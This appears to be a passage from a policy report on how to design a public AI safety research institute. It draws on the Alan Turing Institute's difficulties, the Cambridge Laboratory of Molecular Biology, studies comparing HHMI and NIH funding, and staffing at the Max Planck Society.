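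*Staff cuts* came too late to explain the early trouble. Average staff numbers barely changed between 2023–24 and 2024–25, and the number of scientists rose. Fear of redundancies probably contributed to the no-confidence letter, and a reorganisation of support teams continued after the letter.

*Ministerial pressure* came later still, so it cannot explain what the panel found in 2023, but it made a difficult reform worse. EPSRC had promised five years of funding for work in three areas, and 15 months in, Kyle asked for one priority. Researchers whose health or environmental projects had survived the first round of cuts then learned that their whole field might lose government support.

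The timing suggests that vetoes and short-term funding caused the lack of focus, and that two changes of direction in quick succession caused much of the later turmoil. The mission may also have been too vague from the start, since the panel found no agreement, even inside the institute, about what a national AI institute was for.

### Warning signs

An outsider could have predicted some of this. The table compares two years of figures from the annual report. The last row is calculated from the grants it lists.

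| | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Income | £44.2m | £49.0m |
| Deficit | £8.8m | £9.2m |
| Funds left at the end of the year | £37.5m | £28.3m |
| Average number of employees | 438 | 433 |
| Employees in science and innovation | 117 | 144 |
| Spending on secondments | £997,000 | £266,000 |
| Founding universities' share of grants awarded | 31% | 25% |

The institute's funds fell by £18 million over the two years, as much as its whole core grant for 2024–25, although its income and staff numbers look healthy. The institute says it drew on its reserves deliberately, to start new projects while it reviewed the old ones. Even so, it was paying for two programmes at once and had smaller reserves when the minister wrote.

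The number of projects per scientist and the share of projects that managers stopped each year would have been useful measures much earlier. An institute that almost never stops projects is probably not choosing between good and ordinary work. The founding agreement was another warning, since readers could have predicted that vetoes would make closures difficult.

None of these figures measures scientific quality, and the institute seems to have had less outside scientific advice when it needed more. It had a science and innovation advisory group in 2023, when the panel interviewed one of the group's members. The 2024–25 report lists only a board of strategic partners as advising on the research programme, and the 2026 review recommended "reinstating external scientific advice and scrutiny".

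The official reviewers also had ties to the institute. EPSRC, which organised the 2023 review, had helped found the institute and was its main funder. Two of the seven panel members worked for the defence ministry's science laboratory, one of the institute's partners. The panel was still frank about the institute's faults, but it reported eight years after the institute was founded.

### What independence was worth

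The minister had little formal power over the institute. According to an opinion article in UnHerd (2025), ministers do not choose its chair or chief executive and have no part in setting its strategy, and a 2017 law stops them from interfering in individual funding decisions once they have approved UKRI's overall strategy. On 15 August, the day after the article appeared, the institute published its agreement to do more defence work.

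The government could still influence the institute through its funder, UKRI. In September 2025 the science minister, Lord Vallance, told parliament that the government was working closely with UKRI and the institute to deliver Kyle's vision, according to Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute*. The main recommendation from UKRI's reviewers closely matched what Kyle had asked for nine months earlier, though they may have reached their view on defence independently.

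The trustees could hardly have held out for long. In March 2025 the institute had £11.1 million in free reserves, which it estimated would cover about seven months of operating costs. Its largest other source of income was the defence and security partnership, which also depends on the state.

The Turing Institute's independence did slow and soften the change. Kyle renamed the AI Security Institute and narrowed its remit in a single speech, whereas Turing was still negotiating its new direction a year after the letter. In October 2026 its job adverts still listed the environment and sustainability among its missions, according to the institute's *Vacancy Search Results*. Williamson was planning small, specialised British models for health and infrastructure as well as defence, and named weather forecasting as a national strength, according to KultureGeek's *IA souveraine*.

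The grant agreement could have protected the institute better than its legal status as a charity did. If the agreement had listed the only grounds for withdrawing core funding and required two years' notice, the trustees could have negotiated without risking the institute's survival. Ministers could still have changed the institute's direction, but researchers would have had time to finish their work or find other funding.

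## The Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge

The Laboratory of Molecular Biology (LMB) has less legal independence than the Turing Institute, but its scientists have more control over what they study. It belongs to the Medical Research Council (MRC), a public funder of medical science within UKRI. Samarasinghe (2023), in *Impacts arising from MRC supported institutes and major investments*, counts 12 Nobel prizes shared among 16 LMB scientists between 1958 and 2018.

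The LMB began in 1947 as a small group in the University of Cambridge's physics department. Its members worked in borrowed rooms and later a temporary hut, and their early discoveries included the structure of DNA. In 1962 the MRC opened a separate building for them on the edge of the city. The laboratory now has over 600 staff, of whom about 420 do research, according to its *Recruitment* page.

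### The study in *Nature*

In 2024 *Nature* published an analysis of the LMB's management by Luka Gebel, Chander Velu and Antonio Vidal-Puig. It grew out of a project that Vidal-Puig, a Cambridge medical scientist, wrote for a business course taught by Velu, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *How Cambridge collaboration spurs breakthroughs* (2024). The three researchers went through the LMB's archive, including outside assessments and records of management meetings, and interviewed senior LMB scientists and scientists from elsewhere.

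They concluded that the laboratory's success came from a shared culture, incentives to collaborate, and central oversight of expensive technology (IfM's *Study explores the strategy behind one of the world's most successful labs*). "None of these discoveries was serendipitous," they wrote. A study of one successful laboratory can't establish either claim, because a less successful laboratory might have worked in much the same way. But the archive and interviews are good evidence of how the LMB works and of what its scientists believe made it succeed.

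### How the laboratory works

*Core funding* pays for most of what a research group needs. In 2012 the MRC promised the LMB nearly £170 million over five years, according to the LMB's *LMB has been awarded £49m to study the human brain* (2012). That is about £34 million a year, roughly half the AI Security Institute's present budget before adjusting for inflation. The laboratory divides its money internally. Passmore and Scheres, two LMB scientists, told potential applicants in early 2026 that each group gets core funding for two postdoctoral researchers, two PhD students and all their research expenses.

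Group leaders therefore don't have to win outside grants or teach. This is meant to improve quality by letting them attempt risky work that may produce nothing for years. It should also help retention, because a leader doesn't lose a trained team when a grant runs out. Some groups still raise outside money, but they don't need it to survive.

Most group leaders at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology manage only four to eight people, according to its *Research Groups* page. The laboratory says it keeps groups small because they stay flexible and talk to one another more. Gebel and colleagues add that managers can redeploy a small team quickly when a project ends. The groups have overlapping expertise, so several can work together to match a large team when a subject needs one. But a successful scientist who wants to run a team of 30 will probably have to leave.

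*Shared equipment* makes up for the groups' small size. Anyone at the LMB can use its electron microscopes, high-performance computers and workshops for free, and specialist staff run the facilities. Managers give priority to requests for similar equipment from several groups, which rewards groups for planning together. The groups make their own decisions about scientific resources, but an executive committee decides on major new technology.

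The laboratory also judges a team partly by whether other LMB groups adopt the tools it develops, according to King's College London's *A management strategy for scientific breakthrough* (2024). Colleagues who rely on a tool soon learn whether it works, so this measure is harder to inflate than a publication count. Sharing tools probably helps retention too, because a scientist who leaves loses access to the equipment and the people who know how to run it.

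Leaders who still do research are common at the LMB. Madeline Lancaster, joint head of its cell biology division, still works at the lab bench and uses the time to train her group, according to the LMB's *Group Leaders* page. Richard Henderson, a former director who shared a Nobel prize in 2017, co-authored a paper that the LMB listed among its latest publications in November 2026.

Managers who still do experiments are better at telling a difficult project from a bad one, and good scientists may be more willing to accept their decisions. The same judgement helps these managers choose recruits. However, experiments take time away from management, and combining the two is easier with a group of six than with a department of 100.

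*Early independence* attracts young scientists. New group leaders run their own research for six years before the laboratory decides whether to give them a permanent post. That is slightly longer than the five-year university fellowships that Nurse criticised, and there are no strict publication targets. The six years give the LMB time to judge their work before making a commitment that is hard to reverse, and the chance of a permanent post gives strong candidates a reason to stay.

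The LMB also promotes people it has trained, although many research managers think this makes an institution inward-looking. It reduces that risk by recruiting widely at the start of researchers' careers. Almost 75% of its postdoctoral researchers and about 40% of its group leaders come from outside Britain.

Outside review is the main way to keep permanent posts and secure funding from protecting poor work. A committee of external experts reviews each tenured group leader every seven years, and the MRC reviews the whole institute every five to seven years. The *Nature* study describes reviews every five years that can end a project, a policy it calls "fail fast".

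A five-year review cycle would be slow for a technology company. The policy also works only if reviewers sometimes end projects, and King's College London's account does not cover how often they do. The Turing Institute also had periodic reviews, but it closed few projects until its funder made money conditional on a clearer strategy.

### Pay, hiring and funding since 2025

Gebel and colleagues warned that basic-science laboratories were struggling to recruit the best scientists because drug and biotechnology companies paid more. The problem could be worse in AI, as recent adverts suggest. In January 2025 the LMB sought a group leader to develop machine-learning methods for biology, at £65,940 to £74,448 a year (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *Research Group Leader Tenure Track*). The AI Security Institute pays about the same at the lowest level of its technical scale and almost twice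 as much at the top.

Thirteen months later, the laboratory advertised a similar post in structural biology at £67,979 to £76,868, a rise of about 3%. If scientists accept 20% less pay in exchange for the freedom to publish, the top of that range would be as attractive as a company offer of about £96,000. Many biologists might find that competitive, especially with a defined-benefit pension and a funded group. A machine-learning researcher who could lead a group would probably have much better offers.

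In autumn 2026 the LMB was looking for two more group leaders and would consider candidates senior enough for immediate tenure, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *Curious about how life works?*. One of these posts was in structural studies, the division that had placed both earlier adverts. The vacancies are weak evidence of a recruitment problem, because they could also reflect growth or retirements.

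Competition for such people is increasing within Britain. The privately funded Ellison Institute of Technology in Oxford is recruiting a founding team for "generative biology", according to its announcement, *Generative Biology Institute announces research group leaders*. The LMB works on similar problems. Its scientists built a bacterium with a redesigned genetic code, which they hope to use to make new drugs and materials.

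The laboratory still described its core funding as generous in November 2026, but the MRC has become less generous elsewhere. The MRC's research units, mostly based at universities, used to receive up to about £10 million a year. A new model limits this to £3 million, so some units stood to lose as much as 70% of their core budgets (EdCentral's *Scientists fear funding threat to stellar MRC research units*). Centres funded under the new model can run for up to 14 years, with a review after seven (UKRI's *MRC Centre of Research Excellence*), but this longer commitment is of limited use to a group that can no longer pay its staff.

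In December 2026 the leaders of three internationally known neuroscience programmes were leaving the University of Cambridge after the MRC withdrew core support, and scientists facing redundancy accused the university of mishandling the process (Times Higher Education's *Cambridge ‘mishandling’ job losses after MRC funding changes* (2026)). Core funding frees researchers from applying for grants, but a group that depends on one funder can lose nearly all its support in a single decision, while a scientist with several grants can lose one and carry on.

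Grants were also at risk. In February 2026 the MRC had frozen several of its main grant schemes, and UKRI's head told MPs that the freeze would last until early summer (Times Higher Education's *UKRI chief blames leaks as cuts ‘not well communicated’*). LMB groups could continue on their core funding. But UKRI is moving to a new budget system by the start of the 2027–28 financial year, after the government told it to "do fewer things better" (Times Higher Education's *More ‘tough decisions’ on science spending to come*). The LMB could gain from that policy as an established centre of excellence, or lose if ministers prefer research with quicker economic benefits.

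### Would the same design have worked elsewhere?

The LMB is famous because it succeeded, so drawing lessons from it alone risks survivorship bias. Other laboratories may have had small groups, secure funding and scientists in charge, yet discovered little. The MRC gave many other units core funding and reviewed them every five years, so these practices cannot fully explain the LMB's unusual number of prizes.

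The prize count also somewhat overstates the organisation's merits. Three of the 12 prizes were for work done before the LMB had its own building. Frederick Sanger won one of these in 1958, four years before he joined the laboratory, for research in the university's biochemistry department. The founders were also lucky to enter a new field just as X-ray methods were becoming good enough to reveal the structure of large molecules. The other nine prizes are harder to attribute to a lucky start, although early fame would have helped the LMB recruit later winners.

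A fairer test includes institutions that did not succeed. The historian J. Rogers Hollingsworth and colleagues did case studies in about 200 research organisations in Britain, France, Germany and the United States. They looked for features that distinguished organisations that had made major biomedical discoveries from a control group of highly regarded ones that had rarely made any.

Hollingsworth (2002), in *Research organizations and major discoveries in twentieth-century science*, defines a major discovery as one that led to a new way of thinking about an important problem and was useful to scientists in many fields. To identify these discoveries, the team looked for work that had won a Nobel or another leading prize, or had come close, for example by receiving ten Nobel nominations in any three years before 1940. They then traced each discovery to the organisations where the work took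 place.

The successful organisations could appoint scientists and start new research without outside approval, and they could move quickly into new fields. They employed scientists from a moderate range of disciplines, who talked to one another often, sometimes over meals. Their leaders understood where science was heading, could raise money, and criticised work rigorously without discouraging people. The control group had sharper divisions between departments, more central control of budgets and research programmes, and sometimes so many fields that specialists could not communicate. These problems were worst in very large organisations.

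The table compares these findings with the LMB's design.

| Feature of the LMB | What Hollingsworth's comparison suggests |
|---|---|
| Groups choose their own research | Supported, since autonomy helped and central control of research hindered discovery |
| Small groups that share equipment | Partly supported, since frequent contact across fields helped, though the finding on size concerns whole organisations |
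| Leaders who still do research | Partly supported, since scientific judgement helped, but leaders may not have needed to do experiments |
| Committee decides on major technology | In some tension with the finding that central budget control hindered discovery |
| Long core funding and few outside grants | Not among the features listed |
| Early independence and outside review | Not among the features listed |

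The comparison is therefore better evidence for the value of the LMB's scientific freedom and close contact between groups than for the value of its funding arrangements. Studies of American biomedical researchers can provide the separate evidence needed on the effect of longer funding.

Hollingsworth names six "national champions" with the most major discoveries, including the University of Cambridge, but does not list the LMB separately. The leader was Rockefeller University in New York, which began as a privately endowed institute with no academic departments. It had more major biomedical breakthroughs than all of Germany's Kaiser Wilhelm and Max Planck institutes combined. The Max Planck institutes also have long-term core funding, so secure funding is not enough to produce major discoveries at Rockefeller's rate, although war and the expulsion of Jewish scientists badly damaged German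 research.

One weakness of Hollingsworth's comparison is that researchers who know an institute won several Nobel prizes may be more inclined to describe its leaders as visionary. Success can also produce the features that seem to explain it, because governments leave a famous laboratory alone and scientists from many fields want to work there. Heinze (2009) cites the sociologists Robert Merton and Elinor Barber, who judged in 2004 that the institutional study of discovery was still at a very early stage.

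Another possible explanation is that the LMB hires talented people who would have done well anywhere. Chandra and Xu found that a life scientist's institution has an important effect on their output, according to a Harvard Kennedy School summary. This makes it less likely that hiring talented people explains everything, but it does not show which part of an institution's design is responsible.

### What an AI safety institute could copy

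The LMB's group structure would be fairly easy to adopt. With about 100 technical staff, the AI Security Institute could have 12 to 25 groups of the LMB's usual size. Each group's leader could still run experiments, and neighbouring groups could have overlapping skills, so losing one person would be less likely to end work on a subject. A testing institute also needs its weapons specialists and programmers to work closely together.

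Computing would be harder to share than microscopes. One large experiment can use as much computing time as many smaller ones, so free access for everyone would soon lead to queues. An institute could guarantee each group an allowance and let a scientific committee allocate the rest, favouring experiments that several groups wanted. It would still need far more money for equipment as models grew. Gebel and colleagues warned that even in biology, equipment might become too expensive for a single laboratory.

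The LMB's timetable is too slow for AI. The laboratory discovered a type of immune cell in 2010, and an antibody based on that work entered its first human trial in 2022. A flaw in a chatbot, by contrast, may matter for only a few months before the developer replaces the model. A review every seven years would let an outdated research programme continue through many generations of models.

An institute could keep a researcher's job secure even when a project ends. It might promise a group leader six years of funding but review the group's research topics every year. Outside experts could judge the leader's work over the full six years, giving credit for methods and tools that stayed useful after the models they were first tested on were no longer in use. The LMB's practice of checking whether colleagues adopt a team's tools would work well here and would not require waiting years for citations.

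Government deadlines create a bigger conflict. LMB leaders can choose a difficult question and work on it until they have an answer, but ministers deciding how to respond to a new AI model may need advice within days. If every group has to help with urgent tests, long-term research will keep losing staff time. If a separate division does all the testing, its staff get the stressful work and the researchers lose touch with the newest models. Rotating staff between testing and research would share the burden, provided managers protected the research periods when a new model arrived.

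Public institutes may find it easier to attract researchers with long-term work if companies offer less of it. Google DeepMind has broken up the team behind AlphaFold, the system for predicting protein structures that won its leaders a share of a Nobel prize. The company is moving away from dedicated teams that spend years on one scientific problem, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. Nearly a quarter of the full-time DeepMind staff who co-wrote the original papers have left. But John Jumper, who shared the prize, chose another AI company rather than a public institute, and two AlphaFold colleagues are joining him.

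## Longer and shorter funding compared at Howard Hughes and the NIH

The LMB differs from other laboratories in too many ways for its record to isolate the effect of long funding. American biomedicine allows a closer comparison, because two large funders support accomplished university scientists on very different terms. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, backs people for years and lets them choose their research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, mostly backs projects that scientists have described in advance.

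*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares the careers of scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) and by the NIH. The study is evidence about funding terms, but not about whether a government can run a good laboratory, because HHMI is private.

### The two contracts

The NIH's standard grant, the R01, pays for a particular project, and a panel of scientists scores the applicant's plan. HHMI asks applicants for their research record and a short outline of a research programme. Its investigators keep their university laboratories, but HHMI employs them and pays their full salaries.

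| | HHMI appointment | NIH R01 grant |
|---|---|---|
| Length in the 1990s | Five years | Typically three years |
| Length now | Seven years | Usually four or five years |
| First review | Lenient about results | Weighs progress so far |
| Change of direction | Expected | Possible, but a risk at renewal |
| If renewal fails | Two years of phase-out funding | The grant ends |

Funding security differs more than the written terms suggest. More than 80% of HHMI appointments are renewed, according to the science blog Nintil, which published a critique of the study. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) puts the NIH renewal rate between 1980 and 2015 at 40% for a grant's first period and 52% for later ones. At those rates, an HHMI investigator has at least a 64% chance of passing two reviews in a row, while an R01 grant has about a 21% chance. HHMI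 investigators keep their funding for a median of 16 years.

HHMI is more lenient at the first review than at the second. Its investigators see the first mainly as a check that they have started new projects with uncertain results, but the second depends much more on what they have achieved. In theory, this order encourages exploration because scientists have time to try a risky idea, and to learn from it if it fails, before they have to produce results. If they would lose their laboratories after one early failure, they would have good reason to choose safe projects.

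NIH scientists can explore too, but at their own risk. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2012), in *NIH Peer Review*, recount how the geneticist Mario Capecchi applied for an R01 in 1980 with three projects. Reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put almost all his effort into it anyway. The method worked within four years, the NIH renewed the grant, and Capecchi won a share of the 2007 Nobel prize for it. If it had taken six years, he would probably have lost the grant first. The story comes from Capecchi's Nobel essay, and scientists whose similar gambles failed have no such place to record them.

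### How the study compared the scientists

Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes for promising early-career researchers. Similar panels, often with the same members, choose the prize winners and the HHMI investigators. A comparison with ordinary NIH grantees would mostly have measured the effect of HHMI selecting people who are already successful.

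The two groups were still unequal. Before their appointment, the HHMI scientists had published on average 1.3 times as many papers as the prize winners, and 2.3 times as many in the top 1% by citations. The economists used two statistical methods to account for these differences.

*Propensity-score weighting* makes the comparison group resemble the HHMI group. It starts by estimating *p*, the probability that HHMI would appoint someone with a given record. The estimate used age, sex, degree, type of laboratory, past NIH funding, and the number of high-impact papers on which the scientist was last author, the position biologists usually reserve for the head of the laboratory. In its usual form, the method then gives each member of the comparison group a weight of

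*p* / (1 − *p*)

A prize winner with a 50% chance of appointment counts as one person, and a winner with a 10% chance counts as a ninth of a person. The average therefore depends mostly on winners HHMI might well have chosen.

*Difference-in-differences* compares how much each group changed. If *H* is the average output of the HHMI scientists and *C* that of the comparison group, the estimated effect is

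(*H* after − *H* before) − (*C* after − *C* before)

Suppose HHMI scientists went from 2 top papers each in one period to 5 in an equally long later period, while the others went from 1 to 2. The HHMI scientists gained 3 papers each and finished 3 ahead, but the estimated effect is only 2, because the other group's progress suggests the HHMI scientists would have gained 1 anyway.

Each method compensates for a weakness in the other. Weighting can correct only for characteristics that appear in the data. Taking differences also removes the effect of unrecorded advantages, such as a gift for choosing students, as long as they stay constant over time. It assumes that both groups would have improved at the same pace with the same funding, which is easier to believe once weighting has made them similar. Neither method can correct for a hidden quality that makes some scientists improve faster later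 on.

### More successes and more failures

Judging by the comparison, the HHMI scientists published 39% more papers after appointment than they otherwise would have, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more "flops", papers cited less than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment, adjusting for the papers' age.

Azoulay and colleagues treated the flops as evidence that the funding had changed how people worked, because picking talented scientists should not, on its own, lead to more failures. This argument is weaker than it looks because flops rose about as fast as total output, so the proportion of papers that flopped probably hardly changed. The proportion that became major successes rose by about 40%, which is more impressive.

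The HHMI scientists also worked on newer topics, changed topics more after appointment, and attracted citations from a wider range of journals. But the effect on the age of their topics was only 0.027 years, or about ten days, according to Nintil, and it was indistinguishable from zero under one of the study's methods.

Laboratories with HHMI funding trained about five times as many future winners of early-career prizes as the comparison laboratories. The economists suspect that adventurous students and postdoctoral researchers seek out these laboratories. If so, an institute that gives its senior scientists security could attract better junior staff without offering everyone a long contract.

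### Did HHMI simply choose well?

The most serious objection is selection bias. HHMI interviews its candidates, so its panels learn things that aren't in publication and grant records. The model that predicts appointments explains only 16% of the variation in who was appointed, and Nintil doubts that the rest was chance.

The blog compares the problem to choosing fund managers. The best performers over five years include both skilled and lucky managers. Their records are the same when the choice is made, but only the skilled ones keep performing as well afterwards. If HHMI can use interviews to tell skilled scientists from lucky ones, the scientists it picks will later outperform a well-matched comparison group even if the funding does nothing. The prize winners' output of top papers declined after the matching date, as this explanation predicts.

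Azoulay and colleagues accepted that they could not rule out that HHMI's judges recognised scientists who were about to break new ground. But they argued that the two groups' topics had been equally novel beforehand, and that HHMI's judges were unlikely to be better at spotting such scientists than the prize panels were. They also noted that universities nominated the candidates, so scientists could not simply apply. Nintil answers that universities knew what HHMI liked and could nominate accordingly.

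The size of the effect also depends on the method. The 96% comes from an estimate that the economists say is more sensitive to trends that began before the appointment. Their simpler difference-in-differences estimate is 43%, which is still a large gain and a better figure for a government to plan with, although hidden selection could account for some of it too.

### Money, prestige and scale

Even if HHMI's support caused the improvement, the length of its funding may not have been the reason, because the study measured the combined effect of everything HHMI provides. An HHMI investigator now receives about $11 million over seven years, including salary and equipment, according to Harvard Medical School. The average R01 in 2012 was worth $1.7 million over three to five years. Per year, HHMI pays roughly three to five times as much, before adjusting for inflation, although many NIH scientists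 hold more than one grant. The HHMI title also brings prestige, which helps with recruiting and perhaps with getting papers accepted.

It also measured the effect on elite scientists. Pierre Azoulay has said it is unclear how far the model could expand. A funder that extended it to thousands of scientists would have to include some who would gain less from freedom. This matters less to an AI safety institute, which might have 20 group leaders. Giving them all HHMI's terms would cost about $31 million a year, roughly a third of the British institute's budget but three times the American centre's yearly appropriation. The extra computing needed for AI research would add to that cost.

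When the total budget is fixed, more secure funding for some researchers can leave others with none. The number of scientists who won R01 grants fell from 7,720 in 2024 to 5,885 in 2025, according to AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*. NIH leaders acknowledged that a new policy of paying for several years of a grant at once had probably contributed, because it left less money for new awards. The success rate for early-career scientists dropped from 26% to 19%.

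The NIH's Pioneer awards, which last five years and fund a person's broad programme, are close to HHMI's approach. In an official evaluation of the 35 scientists who won between 2004 and 2006, 94 experts rated the most important papers of the winners and several comparison groups. They judged the Pioneers' work more innovative than that of similar R01 holders and almost as good as that of HHMI investigators. But the same money spent on ordinary R01s would have bought about twice as many papers and, usually, more total citations.

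The Pioneer results suggest that a public funder can offer such terms successfully if it wants a few outstanding results more than a large volume of good ones. Selection is a problem here too, since the Pioneers were already stronger than the unsuccessful finalists before the award. In an earlier evaluation, about 80% of unsuccessful applicants had pursued their proposed research at least in part without the award.

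For an institute whose staff work directly for the state, the NIH's own laboratories are a closer parallel. They employ about 6,000 scientists and offer long-term funding and considerable freedom. Nintil quotes a 2015 article in which Azoulay reported that critics inside and outside the agency thought the laboratories' quality had slowly declined because rigid federal pay and promotion rules made it hard to hire or keep top scientists. No one appears to have tested this properly, and the 2012 essay described the laboratories' internal decisions as too opaque to study. The criticism is at least a reason not to rely on long-term funding to make up for poor pay.

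### How reviewers treat risk

*Incentives and Creativity* left open whether NIH reviewers punish risk-taking or scientists only fear that they do. Azoulay and Greenblatt looked at 103,164 periods of R01 funding between 1980 and 2015. They used the papers from each period to judge how risky the work had been, then checked whether the grant continued. It did after 45% of the periods. The table compares the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth.

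| Sign of risk | How the study measured it | Difference in renewal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | Gap between the grant's most and least cited papers | −9.5 percentage points |
| Disruption | Later papers cite the work but ignore what it built on | −11.1 points |
| Pivoting | Combinations of topics new to the scientist | −6.9 points |
| Standing out | Combinations of topics that other grantees in the field were not studying | −4.0 points |

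Work on topics new to the whole of biomedicine had a better chance of renewal. Reviewers seem to like new subjects but not the uncertainty of leaving one's own speciality or the mainstream. Scientists who told the NIH in advance that they would change direction, and then did, fared no better than those who changed direction without telling it. The penalty was generally larger for people on their first grant.

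Azoulay and Greenblatt do not claim to have proved cause and effect. They could not see rejected applications, and some scientists may have chosen not to reapply. Reviewers may also be right to reject some risky work, since a wide gap between a grant's best and worst papers can simply mean that some were poor. But the riskier grants that were renewed later produced papers that patents cited more often, which suggests reviewers were setting too high a bar for risky work. For the extreme-outcomes measure, this result depended on the statistical controls.

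### Long grants and secure jobs

None of these studies varied the length of funding alone, but Myers and Tham (2023) did in a survey experiment reported in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*. They offered 4,175 American professors an imaginary grant of random size ($100,000 to $2 million) and random length (two to ten years). From a list of five, each professor chose the two most important changes the grant would allow, such as taking on riskier projects or working faster.

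On average, longer grants did not make professors more willing to take risks, but the effect depended on whether they had tenure. Doubling a grant's length raised the chance of choosing riskier projects by about 7 percentage points more among tenured professors than among those without tenure. A professor whose job is up for review in two years may gain little from an eight-year grant. Longer grants did make professors in general less concerned with speed.

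These effects were small. Changing a grant's length by a realistic 15–30% changed professors' choices by only one or two percentage points. Professors would give up only about $57,000, or 7% of the average grant, to make the grant last another year. The answers are hypothetical, and only 3.3% of the professors contacted completed the survey. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that longer grants alone would transform an institute whose researchers have insecure jobs.

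Retention may depend more on whether funding is continuous than on how long each grant lasts. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, studied R01 grants that the NIH renewed, sometimes late. More than a fifth had a funding gap of over 30 days. Every laboratory in the study eventually won its renewal, so the comparison avoids much of the selection problem in the HHMI study.

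In laboratories that depended on a single R01, a funding gap made team members 3 percentage points more likely to stop working in the United States, an increase of about 40%. For students and postdoctoral researchers, the increase was 6.1 points. About half of those who stopped seem to have left the country. Even short gaps had this effect, and gaps of more than 90 days did not have a larger one.

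Employment did not change for professors or for anyone in a laboratory with several R01s. A director who watched only senior staff would therefore have missed the losses. Tham and colleagues did not measure whether the best junior researchers left first. Either way, a reserve that covers a few months of salaries is a fairly cheap way for an institute to keep its teams together while it waits for a late budget.

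### Whether AI moves too fast for five-year funding

All of this evidence comes from biomedicine, and AI changes much faster. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that the length of software tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing about tenfold a year. At that rate, a five-year research plan could soon be out of date.

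Some forecasters think the researchers' jobs could be out of date too. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also from November 2026, the AI Futures Project expected AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. If that is right, a government that hires people until 2032 will pay for several years of work it doesn't need. It should also want quick results now, but longer grants made the professors in the survey experiment care less about speed.

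But forecasts differ widely. The researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation in a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month. An institute that hired everyone for one year because it expected full automation in 2027 would be in a poor position if Erdil is right.

Promising researchers longer employment than the institute turned out to need would not cost much. Suppose the British institute promised 20 of its highest-paid researchers five years of employment and had no use for them after the first year. At £145,000 each per year, plus pension contributions, the remaining four years would cost about £13 million, a fifth of the institute's annual budget. A two-year phase-out like HHMI's would halve that cost. The government might still want people it trusted to check the work of AI researchers.

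Rapid change in a field is a stronger reason to avoid long projects than to avoid long appointments. HHMI's scientists could drop a subject when it stopped being interesting, whereas an R01 holder who did so was less likely to have the grant renewed. AI safety changes every few months, so the freedom to switch subjects should be worth more there than in biology. This favours combining secure jobs, like those at the LMB, with short project cycles. DARPA and ARIA, which fund research at other organisations, instead bring in programme leaders for short terms.

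The experiment by Myers and Tham only partly supports this combination. Longer funding encouraged risk-taking only among people with tenure, which suggests that job security has to come first. But the experiment also implies that short projects would make tenured people slightly more cautious, though also faster. Testing a model before release requires speed, while research on controlling much more capable systems probably needs the longer cycle.

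Job security may also do less to attract the researchers an institute most wants. A researcher who expects AI to take over AI research in 2027 will not give up much salary for a job guaranteed until 2032, and might prefer to earn a company salary while they still can. Job security should appeal more to researchers who expect slower progress, and to those with families or visa concerns.

If managers use the short cycle to score researchers every few months against the original plan, they will recreate the penalty for changing direction that Azoulay and Greenblatt found at the NIH. They could instead ask whether each project is still worth continuing, and count a well-judged decision to stop as good work. The institute would also have to keep paying junior staff between projects, or it would lose people like those who left American laboratories after a funding gap of little more than a month.

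## Permanent and fixed-term posts at four public research bodies

Public research bodies differ in whom they give secure jobs and how soon. Germany's Max Planck Society and France's National Centre for Scientific Research (CNRS) rely on permanent posts for the people who lead their research. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) makes most of its scientists leave within nine years, and RIKEN, Japan's flagship institute for the natural sciences, hires most of its staff for fixed terms. All four have both permanent and temporary posts, so staff with jobs until retirement work alongside others who have a year or two left.

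### The Max Planck Society

The Max Planck Society has more than 80 institutes and research units, which it builds around individual scientists. The society's publication *Scientific Advisory Boards* traces this practice, the Harnack principle, to Adolf von Harnack, the first president of the society's predecessor. The society looks for an outstanding scientist first. That person then decides what to study and whom to hire, according to a profile on the job site Academic Positions.

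Germany's federal and state governments each pay half of the Max Planck Society's core budget, and the society decides how to spend it. The society (2019) put that budget at about 2% of the country's total spending on research and development. Arturo Zychlinsky joined the Max Planck Institute for Infection Biology in 2001 and was running it in 2018. According to de Knecht's *A different kind of excellence* (2018), he thought someone who depended on outside grants could not drastically change subject. His view fits the evidence from the NIH, where scientists who changed direction were less likely to keep their grants.

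Bitkom advises Germany to hire a technical head of international standing before anyone else, which is close to the Harnack principle and carries a similar risk. If the Max Planck Society chooses the wrong director, it may have given a mediocre scientist a budget, a staff and autonomy for decades.

Outside reviews are meant to limit this risk. Since the 1970s, the society has gradually set up a scientific advisory board at every institute. The boards meet at least every three years to judge the quality and originality of the research, and whether the institute's structure and resources suit that research. At the Max Planck Institute for Heart and Lung Research, 90% of the board's members come from other research institutes and over half from abroad, according to the institute's *Scientific Advisory Board*.

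A board that sees only one institute can get used to its standards. Every six years, therefore, the Max Planck Society groups institutes that work on similar subjects and appoints at least two outside experts per group to attend all the board meetings in their field. The reviewers also compare the institutes with rivals in Germany and abroad, according to MPIfG's *Scientific Advisory Board*, a page from the society's institute for social research in Cologne. AI safety institutes could make similar comparisons through their international network, since a national institute usually has no domestic equivalent. The boards only advise, so the reviews protect quality only if the society's leaders are willing to act on a negative one.

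Permanent posts are much rarer among junior scientists in Germany. *Postdoctoral researchers' perspectives on working conditions and equal opportunities in German academia* cites a 2021 report that 92% of academic staff under 45 who were not full professors had fixed-term contracts. In the Netherlands, about 60% of all academic staff had such contracts, compared with 30–35% in France, Britain and Sweden, although countries count these groups differently. The German figure covers academia as a whole, not just the Max Planck Society.

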